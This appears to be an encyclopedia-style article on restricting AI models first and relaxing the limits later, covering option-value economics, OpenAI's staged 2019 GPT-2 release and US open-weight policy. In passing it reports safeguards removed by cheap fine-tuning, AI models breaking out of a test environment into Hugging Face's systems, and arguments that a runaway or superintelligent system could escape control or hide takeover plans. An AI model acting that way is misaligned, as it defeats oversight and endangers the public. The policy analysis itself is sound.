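# Restricting AI capabilities first and relaxing the restrictions as societal defenses mature

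## The case for restricting first, and what it assumes

Restricting AI capabilities first and relaxing the restrictions later is a strategy for AI models that people could misuse, for example to break into computer systems or make biological weapons. A developer or government limits who can use such a model when it first appears. Software makers, laboratories, health authorities and others use the delay to prepare, and access widens as their defenses improve. The main argument for the strategy is that a company can still publish a model it has held back, but cannot take back one it has published.

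Unlike a ban, the strategy aims to widen access eventually. It makes that access depend on conditions outside the company, especially defensive readiness, which is how well society could prevent, withstand or repair the harm a capability makes possible. For example, a model that can write working attacks on old hospital software is less dangerous once hospitals have updated that software.

### Kinds of access

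A modern AI model consists mainly of its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts and that determine the model's output. A model has open weights when anyone can download these numbers. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, use roughly this definition and add that the developer need not publish the training data or code, and may attach a license that forbids some uses. Anyone with suitable hardware can run and modify a downloaded model.

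The main alternative is hosted access. The weights stay on the developer's servers, and customers send requests and receive answers over the internet. The developer usually adds safeguards against dangerous requests. Some are trained into the model, so that it refuses these requests, and others are classifiers, separate programs that screen requests and answers and block dangerous ones. Vetted access is hosted access with fewer safeguards, which the developer gives only to organizations it has checked, such as a security firm that needs to test attacks in order to stop them.

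These arrangements form a scale, and relaxing a restriction can mean any step along it, from blocking fewer requests to publishing the weights. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, propose formalizing this scale. Small models for education would have open weights, research models would require registration and have controls that tighten as capability rises, and the most capable models would be available only to vetted organizations and never as a download. Regulators or an independent standards body would run the scheme, whereas developers now set their own terms. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, places the critical boundary at the public release of weights, because the developer keeps some control at every earlier step.

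### What a developer gives up by publishing weights

A company that hosts its model can watch how customers use it, limit how fast they send requests, cut off accounts, improve the safeguards, investigate abuse and, if it has to, shut the model down. Toh and Jain point out that it can do none of this with a copy that somebody has downloaded.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI releases from 2025 that illustrate the difference. In April, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. OpenAI could not withdraw gpt-oss-120b in the same way, because it was an open-weight model. When the paper was written, people were downloading it more than 3 million times a month from Hugging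 Face, the main public repository for AI models.

Safeguards do not survive publication well either. A user who runs the model at home can leave out the classifiers. Removing trained refusals takes a little more work, since the user has to fine-tune the model (train it further on a small set of examples). Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for under $200 of computing. Hosted models that customers may fine-tune have a similar weakness, but the provider can spot the attempt and close the account. According to Casper and colleagues, people have already modified thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards. A regulator can therefore learn little about the versions in circulation from a safety test of the original model.

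The loss of control has limits. Kapoor and colleagues note that a developer can ask the sites that distribute a model to stop. This halts new downloads from those sites, but existing copies remain, and users can share them through file-sharing networks. Some users will also lack the expertise or computing power to run a large model. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) lists indirect ways to monitor a model after release. Developers can look for abuse of comparable hosted models, check modified versions posted publicly, and embed watermarks or fingerprints that help trace copies. These methods do not let developers recall copies, and they are harder to sustain for open-weight models than for hosted ones.

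Restricting open-weight models also postpones their benefits. Kapoor and colleagues argue that open weights spread decisions about acceptable model behavior beyond a few companies, reduce market concentration and let outsiders inspect a model closely. A hospital or bank can run an open model on its own machines without sending confidential data to anyone. Researchers can repeat an experiment on the same open model years later, which they often cannot do with hosted models because companies regularly retire them.

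### The option-value argument

Economists worked out the general form of the argument in the 1970s, in disputes about land use. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher studied the development of natural areas in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), and Claude Henry considered a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forest in *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (1974). A planner who leaves the forest standing can still build the road later, but one who fells it cannot undo the decision and will regret it if the forest turns out to have been worth more than the road.

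Option value is the worth of keeping such a choice open until more is known. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates the original model in two periods. Let B₁ and B₂ be the benefits in the first and second period, let 1 stand for developed land and 0 for undeveloped land, and let θ be the unknown fact that decides how good development turns out to be. E[ ] means the average over the possible values of θ. If the planner waits, learns θ, and then chooses, the expected value is

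V(wait) = B₁(0) + E[max{B₂(0, θ), B₂(1, θ)}]

If the planner develops at once, the land is developed in both periods, so

V(develop) = B₁(1) + E[B₂(1, θ)]

An analyst who forgets that information will arrive calculates the value of waiting differently, by averaging first and choosing afterwards:

V*(wait) = B₁(0) + max{E[B₂(0, θ)], E[B₂(1, θ)]}

The option value, V(wait) − V*(wait), is never negative, because a planner who chooses after learning the facts does at least as well on average as one who has to choose beforehand. This does not depend on risk aversion, so even a planner who cares only about average outcomes should place extra value on the choice that can be changed.

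Fisher and Hanemann (1986), in *Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection*, applied an argument about building on land to pollution control, which is closer to the case of AI. A regulator who limits discharges into a lake can let them resume after learning that the lake was never in danger, but if the regulator waits and the fish are permanently lost, imposing limits afterwards doesn't help. The case for restricting AI first applies the same reasoning to model weights, which can be released later but can't be recalled once published.

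According to the OECD, the case for waiting requires uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn. Without an opportunity to learn, a planner who waits a year loses a year of benefits and knows no more than before. Economists have disputed how far the result extends beyond the simplest cases. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* argues that it holds more widely than most had thought, but that it fails when people are very unwilling to trade consumption in one period for consumption in another. Publishing a model's weights is at least close to the simplest case, an all-or-nothing choice that nobody can reverse.

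### An illustrative calculation

As an illustration with made-up numbers, suppose a model, once released with open weights, yields a benefit of 10 in each of two periods. There is a 10% chance that it is dangerous, in which case releasing it causes a loss of 150. A developer that waits one period learns for certain whether the model is dangerous, and releases it only if it is safe.

| Choice | Result if safe (90%) | Result if dangerous (10%) | Expected value |
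|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | 20 | 20 − 150 = −130 | 5 |
| Never release | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait one period, then decide | 10 | 0 | 9 |

Releasing now is worth 20 − 15 = 5 and waiting is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, so waiting is better by 4. An analyst who ignored learning would conclude the opposite, because releasing in the second period would then be worth 10 − 15 = −5, so a developer who waited would never release, and waiting would be worth 0. The information is therefore worth 9, which is the option value in Fisher's sense.

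If the possible loss were below 110 instead of 150, immediate release would come out ahead even with perfect learning. But the calculation understates the value of waiting where the developer can offer hosted access, because it counts no benefit from a model while it is withheld. If hosting provided half of the first period's benefit and caused no harm, waiting would be worth 14.

Three changes to the assumptions can each reverse the result.

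- The restriction may stay in place although the model is safe. If the chance that it lifts is p, waiting is worth 9p, and that falls below 5 when p is under 5/9, or about 56%.
- The delay may cause a further permanent loss, over and above the first period's missing benefit. Waiting loses its advantage once that loss exceeds 4.
- Attackers may get an equally harmful substitute, meaning another model or route that gives them much the same capability. If they have a chance s of doing so when the model is dangerous, and the model then stays withheld, waiting is worth 9 − 15s. That is less than 5 when s is above 4/15, or about 27%.

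Each of those limits applies when its problem occurs alone, but in practice the problems would occur together. For example, a restriction might have an 80% chance of being lifted if the model is safe, cause a permanent loss of only 1, and leave attackers a 10% chance of finding a substitute. Each figure is well within its own limit, but together they reduce the value of waiting to 7.2 − 1 − 1.5 = 4.7, slightly less than the value of releasing at once.

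### Five questions about any restriction

Anyone who proposes to restrict a model first and relax the restriction later therefore has to answer five questions. Does the restriction bind the people it targets? Does anyone learn anything during the delay? Does anyone build defenses in that time? Does the restriction end when it should? Can society recover what it lost by waiting?

A restriction works only on people who can't get around it. According to *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026), a state agency or a rich criminal group may steal the weights, buy hosted access through an intermediary, use a comparable model from another country, or distill the hosted model, which means training a new model on its answers. A volunteer who maintains public software has few of these options, so the restriction can hold back the volunteer without stopping the state agency. How often that happens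 depends on how fast each of them finds a substitute. The restriction is most likely to stop amateurs with bad intentions.

Learning is harder than the illustration suggests. Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that current tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe. The same month Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, acknowledged that even after extensive testing it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 could help moderately resourced state programs develop weapons of mass destruction. If Krueger is right, a developer that waits a year may find evidence that its system is dangerous, but finding none would be only weak evidence that the system is safe.

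The same illustrative numbers show roughly how good the alarm would have to be. Suppose that tests during the delay catch a share t of dangerous models and never raise a false alarm, and that the developer releases any model that passes. Waiting is then worth 9 − 14(1 − t), because a dangerous model that slips through brings a benefit of 10 in the second period and causes harm of 150. To beat immediate release, the tests have to catch more than 5/7 of dangerous models, or about 71%, which is a demanding standard but much less so than proof of safety.

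Fisher and Hanemann assume that information arrives whatever the regulator decides, either with the passage of time or from a separate research program. But some knowledge about AI models comes only from use. Hosted access supplies part of it, and Casper and colleagues recommend releasing in stages so that developers can see unexpected uses while they can still change their plans. However, Kapoor and colleagues observe that outside researchers need the weights for several kinds of safety and security research, so a long restriction delays the findings of that research.

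Defenses add to the value of waiting separately from learning. In the illustration, the developer never releases a dangerous model, but restricting first is also supposed to give defenders time to make such a model tolerable. If they could use the first period to cut the loss from 150 to zero, the developer could release the model whether or not it was dangerous, and waiting would be worth 10 instead of 9. The gain is small because the model was probably safe anyway. Now suppose everyone already knows the model is dangerous. Releasing it right away is worth −130, and waiting is worth at most 10, all of it from defenses, because there is nothing left to learn about the model. As models become plainly more capable of harm, the case for waiting depends less on finding out whether they are dangerous and more on whether anyone patches the software and screens orders for synthetic DNA. If nobody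 does this work during the delay, the same loss occurs later.

Whether a restriction ends depends partly on who has a reason to end it. The illustration assumes that the developer relaxes the restriction as soon as the facts allow. A real company may have a reason to keep it, because vetted access to a scarce model may sell at a high price. Officials have a reason too, since an official who lifts a restriction is blamed for an attack that follows, while few people will blame one who keeps it for the benefits missed. How often temporary restrictions persist is an empirical question, but on the illustration's numbers, restricting is worse than not restricting if the chance that the restriction is lifted from a safe model is below 56%.

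### Irreversible effects of restriction itself

The last of the five questions, about recovery, concerns the basis for the asymmetry. The option-value argument assumes that release is permanent and that restriction can always be undone, but the second assumption is not always true.

Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, made the corresponding point about pollution. Environmental damage can be permanent, which is a reason to act early. But policies against it also have permanent costs, such as scrubbers that a power company must install and cannot resell, which are a reason to wait. In his model of a policy with an unrecoverable cost, society should adopt the policy only when the damage from each unit of pollution exceeds a multiple of the threshold set by ordinary cost-benefit analysis. That multiple is always above one and grows with uncertainty,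 so uncertainty can be a reason to delay regulation as well as pollution. Pindyck also reports the economist Charles Kolstad's finding that faster learning calls for lower initial emissions when a policy has no sunk cost, but that uncertainty could either raise or lower initial emissions once part of the cost is sunk.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein accepts the option argument as a basis for regulation, with the same warning. In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), he argues that regulators who know little about the size and likelihood of an irreversible harm should pay for an option to prevent it later. But he cautions that irreversible harms can lie on all sides of a problem, and that the regulation itself may cause some of them.

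Commey names several one-time losses that controlled access to AI models could bring: an intruder compromises the provider everyone relies on, a political faction captures control over access, or the service fails for all its users at once. One could add an attack that a defender would have prevented with access to the model. These possibilities don't make early release right, but anyone who supports restriction because release cannot be undone still has to estimate the losses from restriction and compare them with the harms of release.

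In the later article *Irreversibility*, Sunstein (2010) notes that any loss is irreversible in the sense that time does not run backwards, and he distinguishes two stricter meanings. One is the loss of flexibility, which option value measures, and the other is the loss of something unique. If a commercial product is delayed by a year, most customers still get it a year later, but a patient who dies during a year's delay to a treatment never benefits from it. Fisher and Hanemann add the intermediate case of slow recovery, such as a lake that clears only years after discharges stop, and treat irreversible damage as the extreme in which recovery takes forever. Many losses from delay are probably intermediate, as when a small security firm falls behind the vetted firms and needs several years to catch up.

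The steps of relaxation also differ in how easily they can be reversed. A company that opens hosted access too early can close it again the next day, though it cannot undo the harm already done or take back what users have learned or distilled from the model. The last step, publishing the weights, cannot be reversed at all. The option-value argument is therefore strongest against publishing the weights and much weaker as a reason for limiting hosted access to a small circle of vetted organizations. The case for that limit has to rest on the damage users could do before anyone noticed.

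### Misuse and loss of control

Restricting first is mainly a remedy for misuse, in which a person uses an AI model to help cause harm. Loss of control, in which an AI system acts in ways that its developers and users did not intend and cannot stop, calls for different remedies.

Limiting a model to approved customers does not change how it behaves while it runs. A company that withholds a model from the public may still use it internally, including for research, and could lose control of it there without ever releasing it. Publishing the weights can make a loss of control worse, because nobody can shut down every copy. This is a reason to withhold the weights, but it doesn't establish when withholding them would become unnecessary.

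The other difficulty is that societal defenses may work less well against a runaway AI system than against human attackers. According to Zhang, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats societal resilience as one of four layers of protection, after measures in training, deployment and monitoring. This layer can be strong against people because defenders know roughly what attackers need: materials, money, time and often accomplices. Some of the same work helps against a runaway system, since a well-secured server keeps out intruders of any kind. But a system capable enough to escape its developer's control might also find openings that defenders had missed, and the defenders might be relying on copies of that same system to look for them. Readiness for such a system is hard to define, let alone measure. Toh and Jain address this problem by adding a ceiling on capability above their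 tiers of access. They propose that nobody should build or deploy a system beyond that ceiling, however carefully they choose its users.

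## GPT-2, released in stages in 2019

In 2019 OpenAI tried an early version of this strategy with its language model GPT-2. It withheld the full model at first because it feared misuse, and published four increasingly large versions over nine months, the last of which was the full model.

GPT-2 continues a piece of text by repeatedly predicting the next word. OpenAI trained it on 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages. The full version has 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that make up a model's weights. It could write a page or more of coherent prose, and it beat earlier records on several language tests without any training for them. But it also repeated itself, changed the subject abruptly and sometimes described fires burning under water. On subjects that were common in its training text, such as Brexit or Miley Cyrus, about half of its attempts were reasonable.

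### The February decision

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on February 14, 2019, in *Better language models and their implications*. It worried that people might use the model to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, fill social media with abusive or faked posts, or mass-produce spam and phishing messages. OpenAI therefore released only the smallest version, with a technical paper and the code for generating text. It withheld the full model, the training code and the dataset.

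OpenAI called this an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. It knew that other researchers could reproduce the model, but hoped to limit how many organizations would do so at first and to give the AI community time to discuss what such models might do. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) describes the aim more broadly, including time to test the model for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt. But in February 2019 OpenAI named no level of preparation at which it would release the rest. It promised only to discuss the strategy publicly again in six months.

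According to MIT Technology Review, OpenAI revised its position in May and adopted what it called a "staged release", in which it would publish increasingly large versions, ending with the full model.

| Date in 2019 | Parameters | What OpenAI provided with the model |
|---|---|---|
| February 14 | 124 million | Technical paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | Samples of text from all four sizes; the two larger models, for selected partners only |
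| August | 774 million | Technical report and a standard legal agreement for sharing models |
| November 5 | 1.5 billion | A detector of machine-written text |

OpenAI at first gave the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million, and some accounts still use those figures.

In May, OpenAI also said it was considering how easily different users could produce coherent text with each size of model, how much human help that took, how soon other groups might publish something similar, and whether anyone was already misusing the smaller versions. It weighed these against demand for beneficial uses. In August, OpenAI said that a finding by one of its research partners or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version might still stop the last release. It did not say how serious either would have to be.

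### What researchers learned during the delay

Four institutions studied the unreleased model under agreements with OpenAI. Cornell University tested whether readers believed the model's text. The Middlebury Institute of International Studies looked at how extremists could use the model. The University of Oregon worked on tests for bias, and the University of Texas at Austin studied whether software could still recognize GPT-2's text after fine-tuning.

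The Cornell researchers showed people news articles, some real and some from GPT-2. In one group of readers, 72% judged the GPT-2 articles credible, compared with 83% for *New York Times* articles. A person had picked some of the better samples, as someone running a disinformation campaign would, so the result is better evidence of what a person can do with GPT-2 than of what the model can do alone.

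In a second Cornell survey, readers gave the 355-million-parameter version a credibility score of 6.07 out of 10, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI took the small difference between the last two as a reason to publish the full model. This was a judgment about marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what people can already do with existing tools. Its weakness is that one of those tools was the 774-million version, which OpenAI had itself published three months earlier. The full model scored 0.84 higher than the 355-million version, more than four times the 0.19 difference that OpenAI considered. If a developer compares each release only with the previous one, small increases in risk can add up to a large one. The survey also didn't measure how cheaply people could produce text in bulk, which was much of OpenAI's original concern.

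The Middlebury researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 on white supremacist, jihadist, Marxist and anarchist material, and the resulting models wrote propaganda for each ideology. This showed that extremists could do the same, though OpenAI had no evidence that any had.

During the delay, OpenAI also built a detector by training RoBERTa, an existing language model, to distinguish GPT-2's text from the web pages GPT-2 had learned from. The detector caught about 95% of the full model's text. OpenAI had estimated in August that a detector would probably need 99.9% to 99.99% accuracy in real use, and in November it said that 95% was too low for the detector to be used alone.

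The difference matters because people write most of the text online. Suppose a website receives a million posts, 1% of them machine-written, and its detector is right 95% of the time about both kinds. It flags 9,500 of the 10,000 machine-written posts but also 49,500 posts by people, so only about one flagged post in six is machine-written. At 99.9% accuracy, about nine in ten would be. Attackers could lower the detector's accuracy by fine-tuning the model or changing how it chose words, and anyone who downloaded the detector could practice evading it. OpenAI concluded that websites would also need human judgment and information about where a text came from.

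### Copies by other groups

The day after the announcement, the machine-learning researcher Jeremy Howard wrote *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (Howard, 2019). He estimated that a group could train a copy of GPT-2 in a month on rented hardware for about $50,000, or perhaps twice that if it made mistakes. A group willing to wait ten months could instead buy the hardware for about $20,000. He expected the first successful copy to take at least a couple of months.

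Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, tried to replicate GPT-2 in the spring. *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* says that he spent about 200 hours and €600 to €800 of his own money, while Google supplied the expensive computing for free through a research program. He planned to publish the model on July 1 unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to, and then decided against it. The model also performed poorly. *Addendum: Evaluation of My Model* reports its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, on three standard tests. On one, it scored 109.47, against 8.63 for OpenAI's model, and Leahy doubted that it was even as dangerous as the smallest GPT-2. He had used at least as much hardware as OpenAI, so the difference came from details of the training, and knowing the model's size and general design was not enough to copy it, at least on the first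 attempt.

By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that said they had replicated GPT-2, and Nvidia had trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters. Several developers withheld their own models. Hugging Face decided not to release a large GPT-2. Researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI withheld the larger versions of Grover, a similar model built to study fake news. AI21 Labs, a startup, published only a small version of its text generator. Nobody had published a model of this kind with 1.5 billion parameters, and OpenAI took this as evidence that coordination was difficult but possible.

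Later that month, two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published the weights of their own 1.5-billion-parameter copy. *OpenGPT-2* reported that the copy predicted text about as well as OpenAI's model on most tests. The students, who had no previous experience with language models, adapted Grover's code and used about $50,000 worth of computing, which Google again supplied. Half a dozen groups had voluntarily kept a full-size model off the internet for about six months, and a single group that disagreed was able to end that by publishing its own.

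The students also rebuilt the withheld dataset from public links and published it. According to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023), interest in the dataset surged again after chatbots became popular.

### Why OpenAI took each step

OpenAI said that it released the 355-million-parameter version in May partly because it believed many groups could already train an equally capable model. It also believed that this version carried much less risk than the full model.

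The August release is harder to explain, because the first Cornell study had made OpenAI more cautious about publishing language models, and detectors were well short of the accuracy it thought they needed. Other developers were still holding back their largest models, which suggests OpenAI's restriction was still having some effect. OpenAI seems to have released the 774-million-parameter version mainly because it was next on the schedule. The release did let OpenAI see how people used a stronger model before deciding whether to release the strongest.

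In November, OpenAI gave several reasons for completing the release. The full model was only slightly more convincing than the previous one, researchers could use it to improve their detectors, and OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse". It had found some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no sign that anyone had done so. OpenAI acknowledged that larger models had appeared since August, and said that it had kept to its schedule anyway so that other developers would have a complete example to learn from. The Brown copy had been public for more than two months by then, so withholding the original no longer did much to limit access.

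OpenAI did not make any of these releases because a defense had become good enough. The detector, the main defense it built, fell short of its own standard. The lack of observed misuse was weak evidence of safety, because OpenAI could not monitor what people did with downloaded copies and conceded that it could not know of every threat. By November, it had seen only how people used the smaller versions.

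### Criticism at the time

Howard reported that academic language researchers had reacted mostly with hostility. Many said that GPT-2 was just a bigger version of a known design and that OpenAI was keeping it secret to generate publicity. The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019) portrayed the decision as a break with open source. The charge of hype persisted, and The Next Web covered the final release in November under the headline *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019).

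The more substantial objection was that withholding the model would hinder defenders more than serious abusers. Howard thought the most likely serious abuser was a foreign government, and $100,000 would not stop one. A small organization that wanted to study or counter machine-written propaganda might not have the money. When Gokaslan and colleagues published their copy, they similarly argued that large language models were the best available tool for recognizing text from other large language models, so withholding them weakened the defense. They also said they had repeatedly asked OpenAI for technical details without success.

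Howard ended up undecided about whether OpenAI should have published everything in February. He compared the delay to the custom in computer security of warning people about a flaw before publishing the details, and he thought a few months of warning were worth having.

OpenAI's posts answer part of this. The company admitted from the start that others could copy the model, so its case for staged release never depended on keeping GPT-2 from a determined government. It gave outside researchers about 250,000 text samples from each model at each setting, so they could work on detection without the weights. But only partners OpenAI chose could do research that needed the full model. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* proposes having a neutral board make that choice. The board would bring in a wider range of testers, who would also have less reason to fear losing access if they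 published unflattering results.

### The limits of GPT-2 as a precedent

GPT-2 was a weak model by later standards. In *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20*, Willison (2024) described how anyone could train the smallest version from scratch. Spam and fake news do real damage, but society can usually recover from them, and the option-value argument is strongest for harms it can't recover from. If OpenAI had published the full model in February, the harm would probably have been modest, and the nine-month delay probably had only modest downsides too. The case therefore offers little evidence about what happens when releasing a model too early or too late has serious consequences.

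No one can tell whether the delay prevented harm. Misuse may have been rare because people had time to prepare, or because GPT-2 was not yet good enough to be worth misusing. In November, OpenAI thought misuse would become more likely once such models were more reliable and coherent. Willison's *GPT-2 five years later* (2024) quotes a retrospective essay by Jack Clark, who worked on the release at OpenAI and later moved to Anthropic. Clark still expected well-founded forecasts of harm to come true eventually, but thought that people had a poor record of predicting the timing, scale and severity of harm. This is a serious problem for a strategy of temporary restriction, because a developer that is right about the danger but several years early will spend the delay preparing for attacks that nobody can make yet.

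The evidence is better on practical matters. OpenAI found outside partners, gave them an unreleased model, learned something from them and ended the restriction within a year. But it kept control of the weights throughout, and not all later developers did. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted model before it planned to release the weights, and according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) the weights leaked after 12 days.

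Developers now more often stage access to a single model than publish a series of increasingly large ones, and in 2026 Claude Mythos and GPT-6 Astra went to vetted users before the public. OpenAI went years without publishing the weights of another language model. Hyperdimensional's *Free as in Speech, or Free as in Beer?* still described GPT-2 as the company's last open one, and OpenAI did not announce its plans for a new open-weight model, which Lawfare discussed, until 2025. It had considered releasing one earlier, for reasons that had little to do with defenses. In an October 2022 email to OpenAI's board, which Willison (2026) quotes from the court case *Musk v. Altman*, chief executive Sam Altman proposed releasing a model about as capable as GPT-3, GPT-2's successor, before Stability AI or someone else did. He thought the release would discourage others from releasing similar models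 and make it harder for new competitors to raise money.

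## Open weights in the United States, permitted first and monitored for harm

The United States has mostly let developers publish model weights without permission while officials watch for signs of danger, rather than restricting open models first. Under this approach, the government restricts a class of models only if the evidence justifies it. Supporters consider the benefits of open models proven and most of the feared harms speculative, and they expect the government to have time to act if that changes.

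### NTIA's plan of 2024

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the Commerce Department, published a report on open-weight models on July 30, 2024, nine months after President Biden ordered it. NTIA (2024) advised the government to monitor open-weight models but not to restrict those then available. According to the report's main chapter, *Recommendations*, the evidence of added risk was too thin either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently, and a ban would have prevented some of the research that could improve the evidence.

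NTIA also wanted to keep the option of restricting some models later. Unlike the option in the option-value argument, this one covered only models that developers had not published by then.

NTIA's plan was to collect evidence, evaluate it against thresholds, and act. For each risk, officials would keep a set of indicators, a threshold for each indicator, and a list of possible responses. NTIA especially wanted early indicators, because harm from an open model is hard to undo. It proposed getting some of them from closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, because what closed models can do now is a good guide to what open models will do later. It called the lag between closed and open models the "policymaking runway".

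NTIA's *Appendix* gives an example, meant only as a template. Suppose officials fear that AI will help more people make a weapon. They track how much training a person needs to make it with a model's help, from a specialized doctorate down to none. They also track how hard the materials are to get, from a heavily regulated supplier to a local store. If only people with doctorates can make the weapon, and only with heavily regulated materials, officials do nothing. If a master's degree is enough and suppliers sell the materials without legal restrictions, officials consider restricting either the models or the materials.

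NTIA admitted that the government could not yet monitor many of these risks or respond to them. Some of that capacity now exists. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal testing body, measures how far open models trail the leading closed ones. CAISI put one Chinese model about eight months behind in May 2026 and another about six months behind in July, according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. But these measurements don't establish when officials should act, and *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a comparison of policy in the European Union, the United States, China and the United Kingdom, found no commonly adopted standard for deciding when developers should publish advanced models. The government has also given up one means of acting, an export rule covering model weights that the Commerce Department began to rescind in May 2025, according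 to *The Open Weight Paradox*.

### Estimating marginal risk

NTIA wanted the government to act on marginal risk. A few months earlier, Kapoor and colleagues had published a six-step method for estimating it. One of their worked examples is automated vulnerability detection, which uses software to find security flaws in other software.

1. Identify the threat. An attacker uses an open model to find flaws to exploit. The attacker may be a lone hacker, a small group or a state.
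2. Describe the risk that exists without open models. Attackers already had fuzzers, which feed a program unusual inputs until something breaks, and free tools such as Metasploit. They also had a built-in advantage, because an attacker needs one flaw and a defender has to deal with all of them.
3. Describe the existing defenses. Software makers can run the same tools on their own code first, pay outsiders to report flaws, and layer their protections so that one flaw does not expose a whole system.
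4. Look for evidence that open models add risk. In February 2024 Kapoor and colleagues knew of no attacker who had used one successfully for this purpose. They also doubted that hosting would help much, because a provider cannot easily tell an attacker looking for flaws from a defender doing the same.
5. Ask how easily defenders could respond to any new risk. They could use language models too, and researchers had already used them to improve a fuzzer for open-source software.
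6. State the assumptions. Here they were that defenders would keep better access to the best tools, that they would invest in using them, and that better models would not greatly change the balance between attack and defense.

Kapoor and colleagues concluded that the marginal risk was low. They also judged seven earlier studies of misuse by the same steps and found six incomplete. Those six studies had therefore not shown an added risk, though one could still exist.

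The sixth step makes the conclusion easy to recheck. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into Hugging Face's systems. In *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, Uren (2026) expected open models to be capable of similar attacks before long. He also reported that the Linux kernel project had disclosed 442 vulnerabilities in three days, most likely found with AI tools. Defenders may well still have better access than attackers, partly because Anthropic and OpenAI now give their strongest security models to selected defenders first. One assumption behind permitting open models therefore holds partly because companies restrict closed ones.

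Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that the method does not weigh benefits against risks and cannot cover a risk that nobody has thought of. The choice of baseline also matters, as it did with GPT-2, and the baseline can include models that competitors have already published.

### Waiting for a warning event

Waiting for evidence of harm works only if the evidence arrives in time. In *Open Questions On Open Weights* (Astral Codex Ten, August 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander considers when waiting is reasonable. He claims that people resent even the smallest burden of preparing for a disaster but react strongly, sometimes too strongly, once one has begun. His examples include the September 11 attacks and COVID-19. He thinks campaigning for action beforehand uses up political goodwill and usually fails, so he would reserve it for dangers where waiting for the first warning event would be too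 late.

In his view, hacking is not such a danger. Criminals with open models might do billions of dollars of damage, but the government would ban the models long before the internet collapsed. He also allows that defenders using open models might hold the criminals off, making a ban unnecessary.

He is more worried about biological attacks but reaches the same conclusion. On Wikipedia's list of bioterrorist incidents, the median attack by a non-state group killed no one, and most of the classic agents, such as anthrax and ricin, are poorly suited to killing many people. AI would make attacks twice as effective before it made them a thousand times as effective. He thinks an anthrax mailing that killed two people instead of one would be enough to bring on a ban.

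AI takeover is different, because a superintelligent system that planned to seize power would try to hide its plan until it was sure to succeed. There might be no warning event, and researchers might need years to prepare. But Alexander doesn't campaign against open weights on these grounds. He points out that nobody knows how to align the closed models either, and that if companies learned how, their models would be about six months ahead of the open ones and could help people prepare.

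Alexander himself raises the best objection to his argument about biology. Bioterrorism is so rare, and AI improves so fast, that nobody may attempt an attack between the doubling and the thousandfold increase, so the government would get no warning. If attempts occur at random, at an average rate of r a year, the chance of none in T years is e^(−rT). If the two levels were a year apart, to take an illustrative figure, the chance of no warning would be e^(−0.5), or about 61%, with one attempt every two years, and e^(−2), or about 14%, with two attempts a year. Alexander expects AI to make attempts more frequent as well as deadlier, which would make a warning more likely. He also thinks that hacking will already have alarmed the government by then.

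### Permission by default

Alexander tolerates open weights for tactical reasons, while AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) defends them on principle. It argues that governments should permit powerful open models unless they pose an unacceptable risk that less burdensome measures cannot reduce. Governments should weigh the quality of the evidence as well as the probability and size of the harm, since people would not accept limits on speech, groceries or electricity because of a speculative forecast. Less burdensome measures include banks blocking suspicious payments, security companies fixing flaws, and sellers of fertilizer or synthetic DNA controlling dangerous supplies.

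The essay also argues that seemingly neutral rules favor closed models. A company can comply with export controls or liability rules by controlling customers' access to its models, but not after it has published the weights. If the rules kept open models less capable than the best closed ones, businesses and public agencies would have to rent their most important software from a few firms. Developers had already published about 140,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models and 160,000 of Alibaba's Qwen, a rough indication of how much experimentation such rules could affect.

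The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, adds that open models make it harder for a government to interfere with access to information. It warns that restrictions would weaken American developers while demand for open models continued at home and abroad. It cites a January 2026 study that found open models had reached more than 90% of the capability of closed ones. That is a good reason to want open models, but it also suggests that they will soon have the dangerous abilities of closed ones.

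In the August 2025 essay, AI Frontiers said that even the best models gave bad actors only negligible advantages. The Hugging Face break-in makes that claim hard to maintain for hacking. People are also least sure about a model that has just reached a new level of ability, so the proposed standard, which demands confident evidence, tends to favor publication when they know least. AI Frontiers partly meets this objection by accepting that governments could, if necessary, require outside tests before release and a written justification for the decision. Developers would then have to find out what their models could do before publishing them, although a bad result would not automatically prevent publication.

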